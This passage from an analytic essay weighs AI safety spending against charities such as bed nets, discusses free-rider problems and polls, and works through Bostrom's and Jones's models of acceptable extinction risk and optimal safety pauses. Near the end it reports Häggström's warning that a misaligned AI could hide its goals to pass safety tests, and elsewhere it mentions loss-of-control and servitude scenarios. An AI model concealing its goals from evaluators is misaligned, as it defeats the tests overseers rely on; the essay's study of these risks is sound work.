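| People at risk | 7.6 billion | 8 billion | ÷ 1.05 |
| Cost per life | $132,000 | $375 | ÷ 351 |

The cost of reducing the risk matters most. Lewis's $1 billion buys one year of protection, and donors must pay again the next year. The 2022 estimate assumes that donors pay for 30 years and the benefit lasts the whole century. Such a lasting benefit is plausible for AI, since a method for making advanced systems safe would keep working after the funding ended. It is less plausible for pandemics, because laboratories and monitoring need money every year.

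Nobody has good evidence for either figure. Researchers at the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated a cost of about £2 per year of healthy life by assuming that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would cut the risk by one percentage point. One of them wrote in a comment on Lewis's post that the true cost was probably at least ten or a hundred times higher.

### Correcting for people who die first

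Lewis's figure covers a single year, so nearly everyone it counts is alive for the whole year. The 2022 estimate covers a century but still counts 8 billion people, most of whom will die of other causes within that time.

The average person alive today has about 44 years left. If the catastrophe is equally likely at any time in the century, that person has about a 44% chance of still being alive when it happens. Correcting for this raises the cost per present life saved from $375 to about $850.

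The survivors will also be older. Averaged over the century, people alive today would have a little under 30% as many life-years to lose as they have now. AI safety would then cost about $28 per life-year, compared with $75 for nets at $4,500 per life, so its advantage would shrink from twelvefold to less than threefold.

A few of the children that bed nets save are born after the donor gives. This matters little, because GiveWell passes gifts from its main fund to charities within six months, and the charities spend most of the money soon afterwards.

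The comparison between AI safety and bed nets depends partly on how much worse it is to die at two than at forty. Counting lives treats the deaths as equal, while counting life-years makes the child's death much worse. Some philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, think the harm also depends on how closely a person is connected to their own future through memories, plans and interests. A small child has few such connections, so this view gives less weight to nets and shifts the comparison back towards AI safety, though people who hold it may also give less weight to an adult's distant future.

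### The same estimate with current figures

If the danger falls within the next ten years, about 7.95 billion of today's people will still be alive halfway through that period, so the correction for deaths is very small. The first column of costs below still assumes that $3 billion removes a hundredth of the risk.

That assumption dates from when the field was much smaller. Charitable funders expect to give $1.8 billion in 2026, about 18 times Shulman and Thornley's highest estimate of what the world was then spending each year. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to what others already spend, a dollar now achieves about an eighteenth as much. The last column makes that adjustment.

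| Risk of an AI catastrophe this decade | Cost per life, original effectiveness | Cost per life, an eighteenth as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Hubinger's estimate is higher) | $380 | $6,800 |
| 1% (from Ord's estimate) | $3,800 | $68,000 |
| 0.05% (from the median superforecaster) | $75,000 | $1.4 million |

GiveWell's current average costs per life saved are $5,500 for nets, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants, $4,000 for malaria medicine and $3,500 for vitamin A. AI safety is clearly more cost-effective than all of them in only one of the six cases. It is about as cost-effective as they are with a 1% risk and the original effectiveness, and slightly less cost-effective than nets with a 10% risk and the lower effectiveness.

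Even the bottom right figure comes to about $33,000 per life-year, which is close to the British health service's limit, so Lewis's favourable comparison with rich-country health care holds in nearly every case. It would fail under much more pessimistic assumptions about what the money can do. The curve Jones assumed for safety spending is about 300 times less favourable than the 2022 estimate, which would put the cost at about $110,000 per life even with a 10% risk.

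A donor can judge a particular safety grant by how much it would have to reduce risk to save as many lives as nets would for the same money. At $5,500 per life, $1 million spent on nets saves about 180 people. A $1 million safety grant matches that if it cuts the risk of extinction this decade by about 1 in 44 million. An unusually good project in a neglected part of the field might well do this even when the average project doesn't.

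The charity figures are averages too. GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) explains that the next donation often does less than the average one because charities go first to the places with the most malaria. In its example, the first $1 million saves lives at $5,000 each and the next $2 million at $8,000 each. GiveWell also calls its estimates "often highly uncertain", but that uncertainty is far smaller than the several-thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest figures in the table.

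The two gifts also differ in how likely they are to save anyone. A $5,500 gift for nets buys about 900 of them and will probably save about one child. The same money given to AI safety would save more than 14 people on average, on the most favourable figures in the table, but only because it has about a 1 in 550 million chance of saving nearly everyone. A donor who dislikes such a small chance of success can reasonably choose the nets.

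Work against extinction also prevents smaller disasters, which Lewis's post leaves out. A comment on the post suggests that counting them might raise the value of this work about tenfold. This seems most likely for pandemics, where disasters that kill millions are much more common than disasters that kill everyone. For AI, the increase depends on whether the same research would prevent both kinds of disaster.

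### A person who only wants to protect themselves

Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package against catastrophes would cost 330 million Americans about $1,210 each if they split it equally. On the cautious assumptions, its $646 billion benefit is worth about $1,960 each. If everyone pays, the average American therefore gains about $750, even counting only the benefit to themselves.

If only one American pays the $1,210, the total benefit is still about $1,960, assuming each dollar does equal good. But all 330 million Americans share that benefit, so the person who paid gets about 0.0006 cents of it. Their own chance of dying in a catastrophe falls by about 1 in 600 billion, compared with 1 in 1,800 if everyone pays.

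Economists call this a free-rider problem. Each person does best if everyone else pays and they don't, so if payment is voluntary and people are selfish, nobody pays. This is true however bad the catastrophe would be for the person deciding, since almost all of their protection comes from other people's money.

A selfish person also has better ways to buy safety. At the cautious calculation's value of $7 million per life, $1,210 spent on safety should reduce the buyer's risk of death by at least 1 in 5,800. A safer car or a medical test might do that. Donating the money to the package would fall short of that reduction by a factor of about 100 million.

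Even under more alarming assumptions, the donation isn't worth it for the donor's own safety. If the risk this decade is 10% and $3 billion would remove a hundredth of it, each dollar lowers the donor's own risk by 1 in 3 trillion. Nearly everyone values their own life at less than the $3 trillion needed to make that reduction worth a dollar.

Caring about family and friends adds little to the case for donating. On the same favourable assumptions, and with each life valued at $14.2 million, a donation is worth the money only to someone who cares about roughly 200,000 people as much as themselves. That is far more people than most of us know, so anyone who gives for this reason already cares about strangers.

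### What self-interest supports

A tax avoids the free-rider problem because other people pay it too. If they accept Shulman and Thornley's estimates, a selfish American who would refuse to donate $1,210 should still vote for a $1,210 tax that funds the package, because only the tax buys them a noticeable amount of protection.

This holds for the average American but not for everyone. An 85-year-old has little chance of living another ten years, so they would lose from a flat charge that paid for safety a decade from now. Someone on a low income might sensibly prefer to keep the $1,210. A tax that rises with income would help the low-income person but not the 85-year-old.

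Safety rules work in a similar way. A company that delays a product for safety tests loses sales to rivals that don't, while everyone shares the benefit of its caution. If the law requires the same tests of every company, no company loses sales to a rival that skips them, which would ease the race that Jones described to Gilson.

Even the few people who could change the risk on their own may have too little selfish reason to be careful. Suppose an executive could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points if they delayed a new system. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, that reduction is worth $14,200 to an average American. It would be worth more to a rich executive, but the delay could cost their company billions.

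The same reasoning applies to agreements between countries. The agreements have to be enforceable, or each country can sign and then leave the work to the others.

Self-interest is a much weaker reason to campaign for any of this. Shulman and Thornley point out that working for a safer world is in few people's interest, even though many would benefit from one. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a referendum on the package. The expected value to them of the $750 gain is then less than a hundredth of a cent, which is too little to justify going to the polling station. If they are going to vote anyway, the gain is still a reason to vote yes.

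For a voter who also cares about other Americans, a 1 in 10 million chance of securing the package is worth about $25,000, because its net benefit to the whole country is $246 billion. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect people who are willing to make sacrifices for others to do the early work of publicizing the risk and getting policies onto the agenda. Once a policy comes to a vote, selfish citizens can support it with almost no sacrifice.

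A fund could offer a middle course between donating alone and paying a tax by collecting pledges and charging nobody until the pledges reached a target. Citizens may be willing to contribute only if enough others do, a point Shulman and Thornley take from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein. But a selfish person would still prefer to let others reach the target, so this works best for people who are willing to do their share but don't want to be the only ones.

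### What would the public pay?

Surveys provide plenty of evidence that Americans want AI made safer, but much less about how much they would pay for it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported in October that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

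People seem to prefer restricting AI to banning it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and beat a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but the independent polls show a similar preference.

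None of these answers required respondents to give anything up. A seven-country experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came a little closer to a real trade-off by asking people to choose between two proposed regulations. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. People generally preferred rules that aimed at safety, were written by governments and applied internationally. But the proposals had no price, so the results don't show how many people would still choose safety if it added $100 to their taxes.

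Concern about extinction may not lead to much action either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Yet *The psychology of existential risk* (Practical Ethics, 2019) describes a preliminary study in which most people judged extinction to be very bad and thought governments should invest resources to prevent it. The two findings are consistent if people see preventing extinction as a job for governments and don't expect to act themselves.

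Jones says an average American should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That figure comes from the value of a statistical life, not from asking people about AI. A direct test would describe a programme, its effect on the risk and its cost in taxes, then ask people whether they would vote for it. Showing different groups different prices would let researchers find the price at which support falls below half. The test should ask about a vote rather than a donation, because a question about donations would mostly measure how willing people are to pay when others might not.

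A useful programme need not cost much. Matching what charitable funders expect to give in 2026 would cost each American a little over $5 a year. The $100 billion a year that Jones favours would cost each American nearly $300, and it is much harder to infer support for that from the polls.

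## How much extinction risk would people alive today accept for growth and longer lives?

Even without an AI catastrophe, nearly everyone alive today will die within a century, mostly from age and disease. The case for safety so far has treated such a catastrophe as the main threat to their lives, but advanced AI might also prevent these other deaths. Someone who cares only about people now living could therefore want it built even at a considerable risk of extinction.

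How much extinction risk people alive today should accept depends mainly on how much longer AI would let them live. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) finds that with η at 2 or 3, much faster economic growth alone justifies a risk of only about 2% to 5%, but the limit rises above 25% if AI also halves death rates. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from a limit of 97%, assuming people would live another 1,400 years. A pure time preference of 3% a year lowers that limit to about 44%.

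### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, replies that everyone alive today will eventually die even if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. The surgery might kill the patient, but the disease will kill them without it, and a successful operation would give them many more years in better health. He prefers this to some critics' comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette loses nothing.

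This challenge is especially awkward for the present-people reply. On an impersonal view, a few decades of delay matter little beside the vast number of future lives at stake, but many people alive today would die before the delay ended. Anyone who appeals to their interests has to count the deaths AI could prevent as well as those it could cause.

### What is growth alone worth?

Jones first worked out the figures below in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In its simpler model, people choose how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% risk of extinction. Jones calls the risk values "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-off.

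Jones values a year of life at $250,000 and puts the average American's annual consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption in this model. With a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss from one more year of AI use is 1% of 6, or 0.06 years of consumption, for each year of life at stake. The extra growth is worth 0.10 years of consumption, so people should accept the risk.

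As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. They should switch the AI off when it reaches ten years of consumption, because the cost then equals the benefit. How soon that happens depends on η:

| η | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
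| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, people should never switch the AI on, at any value of η in the table. The loss from each year of use would then be 0.12, while the gain would still be only 0.10.

The model has no growth while the AI is off, which overstates the benefit of using it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. With η just above 1, the best length of time to use the AI then falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts total risk from about 31% to 14%.

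In a second model, Jones includes ordinary growth from the start and has people choose once whether to adopt AI. If they adopt it, they face a single risk of extinction, and the survivors enjoy 10% growth instead of 2%. With η = 2, each person's future is worth 325 years of today's consumption without AI, and 342 years with AI if they survive. Adopting AI therefore makes sense only if the risk of extinction is below 4.9%.

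The gain is small because, when η = 2, getting richer can add only a little to the value of a year of life. On this scale, that value is 6 now and can never exceed 7. At the 30% growth used in earlier sections, the limit would be 6.3%. Jones also tries a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite at once, which raises the limit only to 7.1%.

The transfer objection relies on growth discounting, which is strong when η is high, but a high η also makes growth a poor reason to risk extinction. Someone who uses η = 2 to argue that safety spending helps people who will be too rich to need it can't also argue that getting rich is worth a 20% chance of death.

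Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they would accept more risk. With η = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept a risk of 10%, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept 2.4%.

### Why do longer lives change the answer?

AI that could make the economy grow by 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore repeats the calculation with the death rate falling from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risks are:

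| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With η at 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the extinction risk people would accept far more than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. A rich person gains little from another dollar, but can enjoy another year of life as much as the last one.

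A rough calculation accounts for most of the increase. The model discounts the future by 1% a year, and the death rate adds another 1%, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of wellbeing worth a third more. That gain would justify an extinction risk of up to 25%, which is close to the limits for η = 2 and η = 3.

Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, including people not yet born. But in this model the birth rate only lowers the discount rate, so the same figures describe people alive today if they have a pure time preference of 1% a year. The bigger problem is that a 1% death rate implies that they have 100 more years to live on average, when they have about 44. If they have 40 years left and AI doubles that to 80, the highest extinction risk they would accept with η = 2 is 40% instead of 29%. If AI doesn't lengthen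 their lives, it is still only 5.6%.

Caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk further if AI also extends lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with η = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because people have more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure depends heavily on the discount rate chosen. At that rate, the combined discount and death rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so a stream of wellbeing is worth eleven times as much with AI.

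### The 97% limit

Bostrom compares lifespans and leaves out growth. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. After superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Suppose the choice is between launching superintelligence now, with a probability x of killing everyone at once, and never launching it. Launching raises average remaining life if

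**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

which is true for any x below 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, people would still have 140 years left on average, even though nine times out of ten they would have none.

A much smaller medical gain would still justify a large risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years, leaving people 60 years to live instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also expects life to get better. If each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year now, the limit would rise to 67%.

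The same assumptions make safety work more valuable. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.4 years to the average life if people have 40 years to lose, and 14 years if they have 1,400. So the prospect of very long lives is a reason to object to delaying AI, but it also strengthens the case for safety research that doesn't delay it.

### Giving less weight to distant years

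Most of those 1,400 years are centuries away. Growth discounting is no reason to count them for less, but pure time preference is. If people discount later years at a rate δ, a steady risk of death m makes their remaining life worth 1/(m + δ) years. Writing m₀ for the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ for the risk after a successful launch, the limit becomes

**1 − (m₁ + δ)/(m₀ + δ)**

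Without superintelligence, m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%. At δ = 3%, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years only about 33, so the limit is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. Living forever would raise it only to 45%, so the arbitrary choice of 1,400 is not a serious objection to this version of the model.

Impatience makes people accept less extinction risk in this trade, because they would be risking years they have now for years they would get much later. This is unusual, since impatience usually weakens the case for spending on safety. At a discount rate of 33% a year, which adults showed in experiments that Growiec and Prettner cite, the highest extinction risk people would accept is about 7%.

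Even people who are not impatient may also value each extra year less the more years they have. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to either die now or double their remaining years. If they valued every year equally, they should be indifferent, and a small bonus such as $10,000 should persuade them to accept the toss.

To allow for this, Bostrom raises the discounted number of years to a power below 1. Health economists usually estimate this power at between 0.65 and 0.85, and the main version of the model uses 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, instead of twice. The limit at δ = 3% drops from 44% to 35%:

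| Pure time preference | 1,400 years, all years count equally | 1,400 years, extra years count for less | 60 years, all years count equally | 60 years, extra years count for less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% | 33% | 26% |
| 1.5% a year | 61% | 50% | 21% | 16% |
| 3% a year | 44% | 35% | 15% | 11% |
| 5% a year | 32% | 25% | 11% | 8% |

A 10% risk, roughly Hubinger's estimate for the coming decade, is below every limit in the table but one. So on nearly all of these assumptions, people alive today would do better to accept it than to go without superintelligence forever. Bostrom uses separate models of timing to examine whether they would do better still to wait until the risk is lower.

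Even the lower figures may be too high, partly because the model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. Many of the deaths in the model therefore come early, but most people die old. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, those years would be worth about 23 discounted years at δ = 3%, instead of 18, and the limit on acceptable risk would be 28% instead of 44%.

The power of 0.74 may also understate how cautious people are, because it implies that they would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance has a power of about 0.15. With δ = 3%, that person would accept a risk of at most between 8% and 9% for the 1,400-year life. Even with no pure time preference, the limit would be 42%, compared with the original 97%.

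### Would it be right to kill most people so that a few could live longer?

The go/no-go model's verdict depends only on average remaining life. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the share of the population expected to die. Suppose a treatment were certain to kill 97% of people but would let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so the treatment would pass, even though most people would find it monstrous.

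Bostrom has replied that the 97% was not meant as an acceptable risk. It is only the threshold for whether average lifespan goes up, and the later models include other things that matter. Killing a random part of the population may also be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. And a lottery with equal chances still leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

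These distinctions are fair, but the later models have the same problem. With a limit of 35%, it would still be worth killing 2.9 billion of the 8.3 billion people alive today for the sake of the rest. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. If it is, the acceptable risk is lower. One reason to think it worse is that survivors could have descendants, though that matters only to someone who cares about people not yet born.

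The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient decides about their own operation, while a few companies or governments would decide about superintelligence for everyone. People of different ages would accept different levels of risk. With δ = 3%, and if everyone lived exactly as long as expected, someone in their early seventies with 12 years left should accept a risk of up to 69%. The limit would be 33% for someone in their early forties and 9% for a child under five.

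Bostrom recognises this conflict and says that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch. He also warns that the paper's analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Is a long life worth the sum of its years?

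Some people think that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and that more years would add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. On a strict version of this view, a healthy 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 has almost nothing to gain from living to 1,400, but would lose 40 valuable years if humanity went extinct now.

The acceptable risk would then depend on how much better those 40 years could become. If superintelligence made them twice as good, the limit would be 50%. If it only made people richer, and η = 2, the value of a year of life could rise from 6 to 7 at most, and the limit would be 14%.

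Bostrom accepts that this view would justify a much longer wait, but rejects the view itself. Old age now often brings illness, pain and loneliness, so people may understandably not want much more of it. They might feel differently if they and their friends and family were young and healthy again. Even now, many old people value their lives highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would not give up more than a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

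The study is good evidence that life is still valuable after 70. It is much weaker evidence on whether a person's 900th year would be worth as much as their 50th, since nobody has lived that long. The 20-year gain is a safer basis for the argument because it requires only a modest extension of lives that people already know how to value.

### What if AI doesn't make people live longer?

The 1,400-year figure is an assumption about what superintelligence could do, and no experiment supports it. Bostrom considers it conservative because it assumes no reduction in the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young adults today. But it also assumes that ageing can be stopped, that superintelligence would find out how, and that everyone would get the treatment in time.

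If years far in the future count in full, the argument holds even if a successful launch is unlikely to lengthen lives. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that it leads to 1,400-year lives, and otherwise people live no longer than they would have without it. Their average remaining life would be 176 years, and the limit would still be 77%. But with δ = 3%, the limit would be only 7%. The same figures apply if the treatment certainly works but only a random tenth of people ever get it.

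The limit also depends on how soon death rates fall after the launch. If that took 20 years, the limit would drop from 44% to 21%. Bostrom notes that new medicines have to go through long clinical trials and then reach people around the world, although he makes this point about AI that falls short of superintelligence.

Longer lives may not require superintelligence. Narrower AI built for medical research might find treatments for ageing, or researchers might find them without much help from AI. If people could expect such treatments in 20 years, they would have about 865 years left on average without superintelligence, instead of 40. The 97% limit on acceptable extinction risk would then fall to 38%, even with no discounting.

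Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing, or even being able to foresee one, would make it worth waiting longer for superintelligence. But he thinks this scenario is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. Short timelines would leave less time for other research to succeed first. Nobody knows how likely that research is to succeed, and the go/no-go model sets the chance at zero.

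The model also treats death as the worst that can happen. Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would make a higher risk of losing control acceptable. But survivors could live in permanent servitude, or in conditions worse than death, under the AI or under the people who controlled it. A serious chance of such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk, and longer lives would make them worse.

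## When is a delay for safety worth it to people alive today?

Suppose launching superintelligence now would carry a 20% risk of extinction. At the real death rate, waiting another year is worth it to people alive today if it cuts that risk by at least about half a percentage point. The threshold in Bostrom's model is 1.9 points, which is too high because people in the model die at more than three times the real rate.

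Neither figure applies to safety work that doesn't delay AI. The deaths that AI might prevent are a reason to avoid delay, but much safety work costs money without delaying AI.

### Money and time

Hiring more safety researchers costs a company money but may not delay its next model, whereas holding back a finished model for six months of tests delays its release. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI company that can get chips for safety research from two places. It can take them from its customers, which reduces service but doesn't slow AI development, or from the research that makes AI more capable, which delays later models.

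People who want superintelligence soon have a strong reason to fund safety work that doesn't delay it. If superintelligence would let people live 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, removing one percentage point of risk without delay gives the average person 14 more years of expected life, 35 times the gain if AI didn't extend lives. But the prospect of such long lives also increases what people lose from delay.

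### The delay rule

The appendix to Bostrom's paper contains the formulas needed to calculate the loss from a delay. As before, m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (2.5%), m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (about 0.07%), and p is the chance that the launch kills everyone.

Waiting a year changes the average person's remaining life in three ways. First, 2.5% of people die during the year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of 1,400 more years. Averaged over everyone, that is a loss of 0.025 × 0.8 × 1,400, or 28 years. Second, people get about one more year of ordinary life before they face the risk. Third, every percentage point by which the risk falls adds 14 years. The wait costs 27 years on balance, so it pays only if the risk falls by more than 27/14, or 1.9 points. In general, another year pays if

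**cut in risk > m₀(1 − p) − m₁**

A month's delay needs to cut the risk by only about a twelfth as much as a year's, so a month of tests is worthwhile if it removes 0.16 percentage points. A delay must cut the risk by more when AI is safer, because people who die waiting then miss a better chance of a longer life. To be worthwhile, a year's delay must remove 2.2 points at a risk of 10% and 1.2 points at 50%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, a cut of a third of a point would justify a year's delay at a risk of 20%, and any cut would justify it if superintelligence would add nothing.

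To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed share g of the remaining risk each year. Starting from p₀, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). People should wait until the yearly cut, rp, no longer clears the bar. That happens when the risk has fallen to

**p\* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)**

and getting there takes (1/r) × ln(p₀/p\*) years. If the risk is already below p\*, they should launch at once. The waits below come from Bostrom, and the launch levels from the formula:

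| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. Fast research makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify waiting. If research cuts the remaining risk by 1% a year, people facing a 50% risk should launch immediately, because the first year of waiting would lower it by only half a percentage point.

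The exact dates make little difference to average remaining life. Starting from a 20% risk with progress of 10% a year, the best wait, eight months, raises it from 1,120 years to 1,121. Waiting five years would lower it to 1,094, a loss of about 2%, which is less than the effect of misjudging the risk by two percentage points.

Under the formula, safety work done in advance may lead people to launch sooner rather than at a lower risk. Suppose such work lowers the starting risk from 50% to 20%, and research then continues to remove 10% of the remaining risk each year. People now wait eight months instead of 9.4 years, but they launch at a 19% risk either way. They gain about 210 years each, entirely from launching sooner. Binder (2021) raises a related worry in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier model of the same trade-off. Selfish developers would accept bigger gambles than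 humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk.

### How many people die during a delay?

The model's 2.5% annual death rate comes from assuming that a child and an 80-year-old are equally likely to die next year. That rate implies about 207 million deaths a year among 8.3 billion people, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 0.75%.

When every year of life counts equally, this simplification doesn't affect a choice between launching now and never launching, since average remaining life is 40 years in either case. For a short delay it matters a lot, because the only people who miss the launch are those who die during the wait. With the real death rate in the delay rule, the bar drops sharply:

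| Cut in risk needed to justify one more year, at a risk of 20% | Death rate of 2.5% | Death rate of 0.75% |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Pure time preference of 3% a year | 1.3 points | about zero |
| The same, and life after AI is twice as good | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |

At the real rate and a pure time preference of 3%, a year's delay leaves people almost as well off even if safety doesn't improve, because they enjoy another year of their current life before risking it. If life after AI would be much better, impatience is instead a reason against delay, because delay postpones the better years.

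The death rate also affects the best waiting times. Today's population will die faster as it ages, at a little over 1% a year in the late 2030s. With those death rates, no time preference and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is eight or nine years if the initial risk is 20%, compared with eight months under Bostrom's death rate. If the initial risk is 50%, the best wait is about 16 years instead of nine. If it is 10%, roughly Hubinger's estimate for the coming decade, the best wait is three or four years, whereas Bostrom's death rate implies launching at once.

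Even without counting future generations, the timing model supports much longer delays than its published tables suggest. This conclusion assumes that safety research makes steady progress during the delay, and nobody has measured that progress.

### Why might a late pause be better?

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. In a more elaborate model, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, developers can't yet build superintelligence, so safety researchers work on theory and weaker systems. The second begins when developers have built a fully capable system but haven't deployed it widely. Researchers can then study the system itself, test it under restrictions and use it to help with their work.

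Bostrom expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months of the second phase and fast progress for about another year. Once the easy problems are solved, he expects progress to return to its earlier pace for a few years and then become very slow.

An example with invented numbers shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system first exists, and researchers reduce it at a rate of 90% a year for three months, then 50% a year for twelve months, then 10% a year. After 15 months the risk is 5.6%. At that point, progress of 50% a year would still be worth waiting for, but progress of 10% wouldn't, so people should launch. The same is true at the real death rate. If they had instead waited 15 months in the first phase, before the system existed, when progress was 10% a year, the risk would have fallen only to 17.5%.

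When the people in the model can also choose the pace of the first phase, they often do best to speed it up and save their waiting for the second. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice is risky because it depends on the pause happening. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a few months, so competition could prevent the pause, and hurrying would then just leave less time for safety research.

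Another version of the model adds tests. The new system's risk is unknown at first, with seven levels from 1% to 99% equally likely and an average of 50%. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. Ignoring any safety progress in the meantime, one pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and one failure raises it to 80%. The best policy is to launch soon after a run of passes and keep working after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance.

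These tests work only if the system can't cheat. Häggström warns that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would probably understand its situation well enough to hide those goals, and he points to growing evidence of such awareness in existing systems. If it did hide them, passing the tests would be much weaker evidence of safety.

The world could also become more or less dangerous during the pause. Bostrom thinks systems just short of superintelligence are more likely at first to raise death rates than to lower them, since they could help people make biological weapons or start wars, while new medicines take years to reach patients. That would favour a shorter pause. A longer one could make sense if age-related decline were about to slow by 90%, because fewer people might then die during a 50-year wait than would die during a ten-year wait now. In a reply to critics, Bostrom adds that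 AI short of superintelligence may speed up research on ageing, which is another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

### What if safety research achieves little?

Gan models pauses from the perspective of a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, which might not kill most people.

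The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan stresses that they are judgements, not estimates. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk. At the usual level of effort, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later risk.

The regulator promises to keep the risk in any month to at most about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival country might otherwise take the lead. To keep the first promise, safety research has to cut the monthly danger from the final system by a factor of 57. That takes at least 17 months with every chip used for safety research, and the deadline allows 30 months in all. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

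Gan finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Under this policy, the company puts all its computing power into safety for a year, then develops AI along the original path. The available computing power quadruples during that year, so development then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The risk falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

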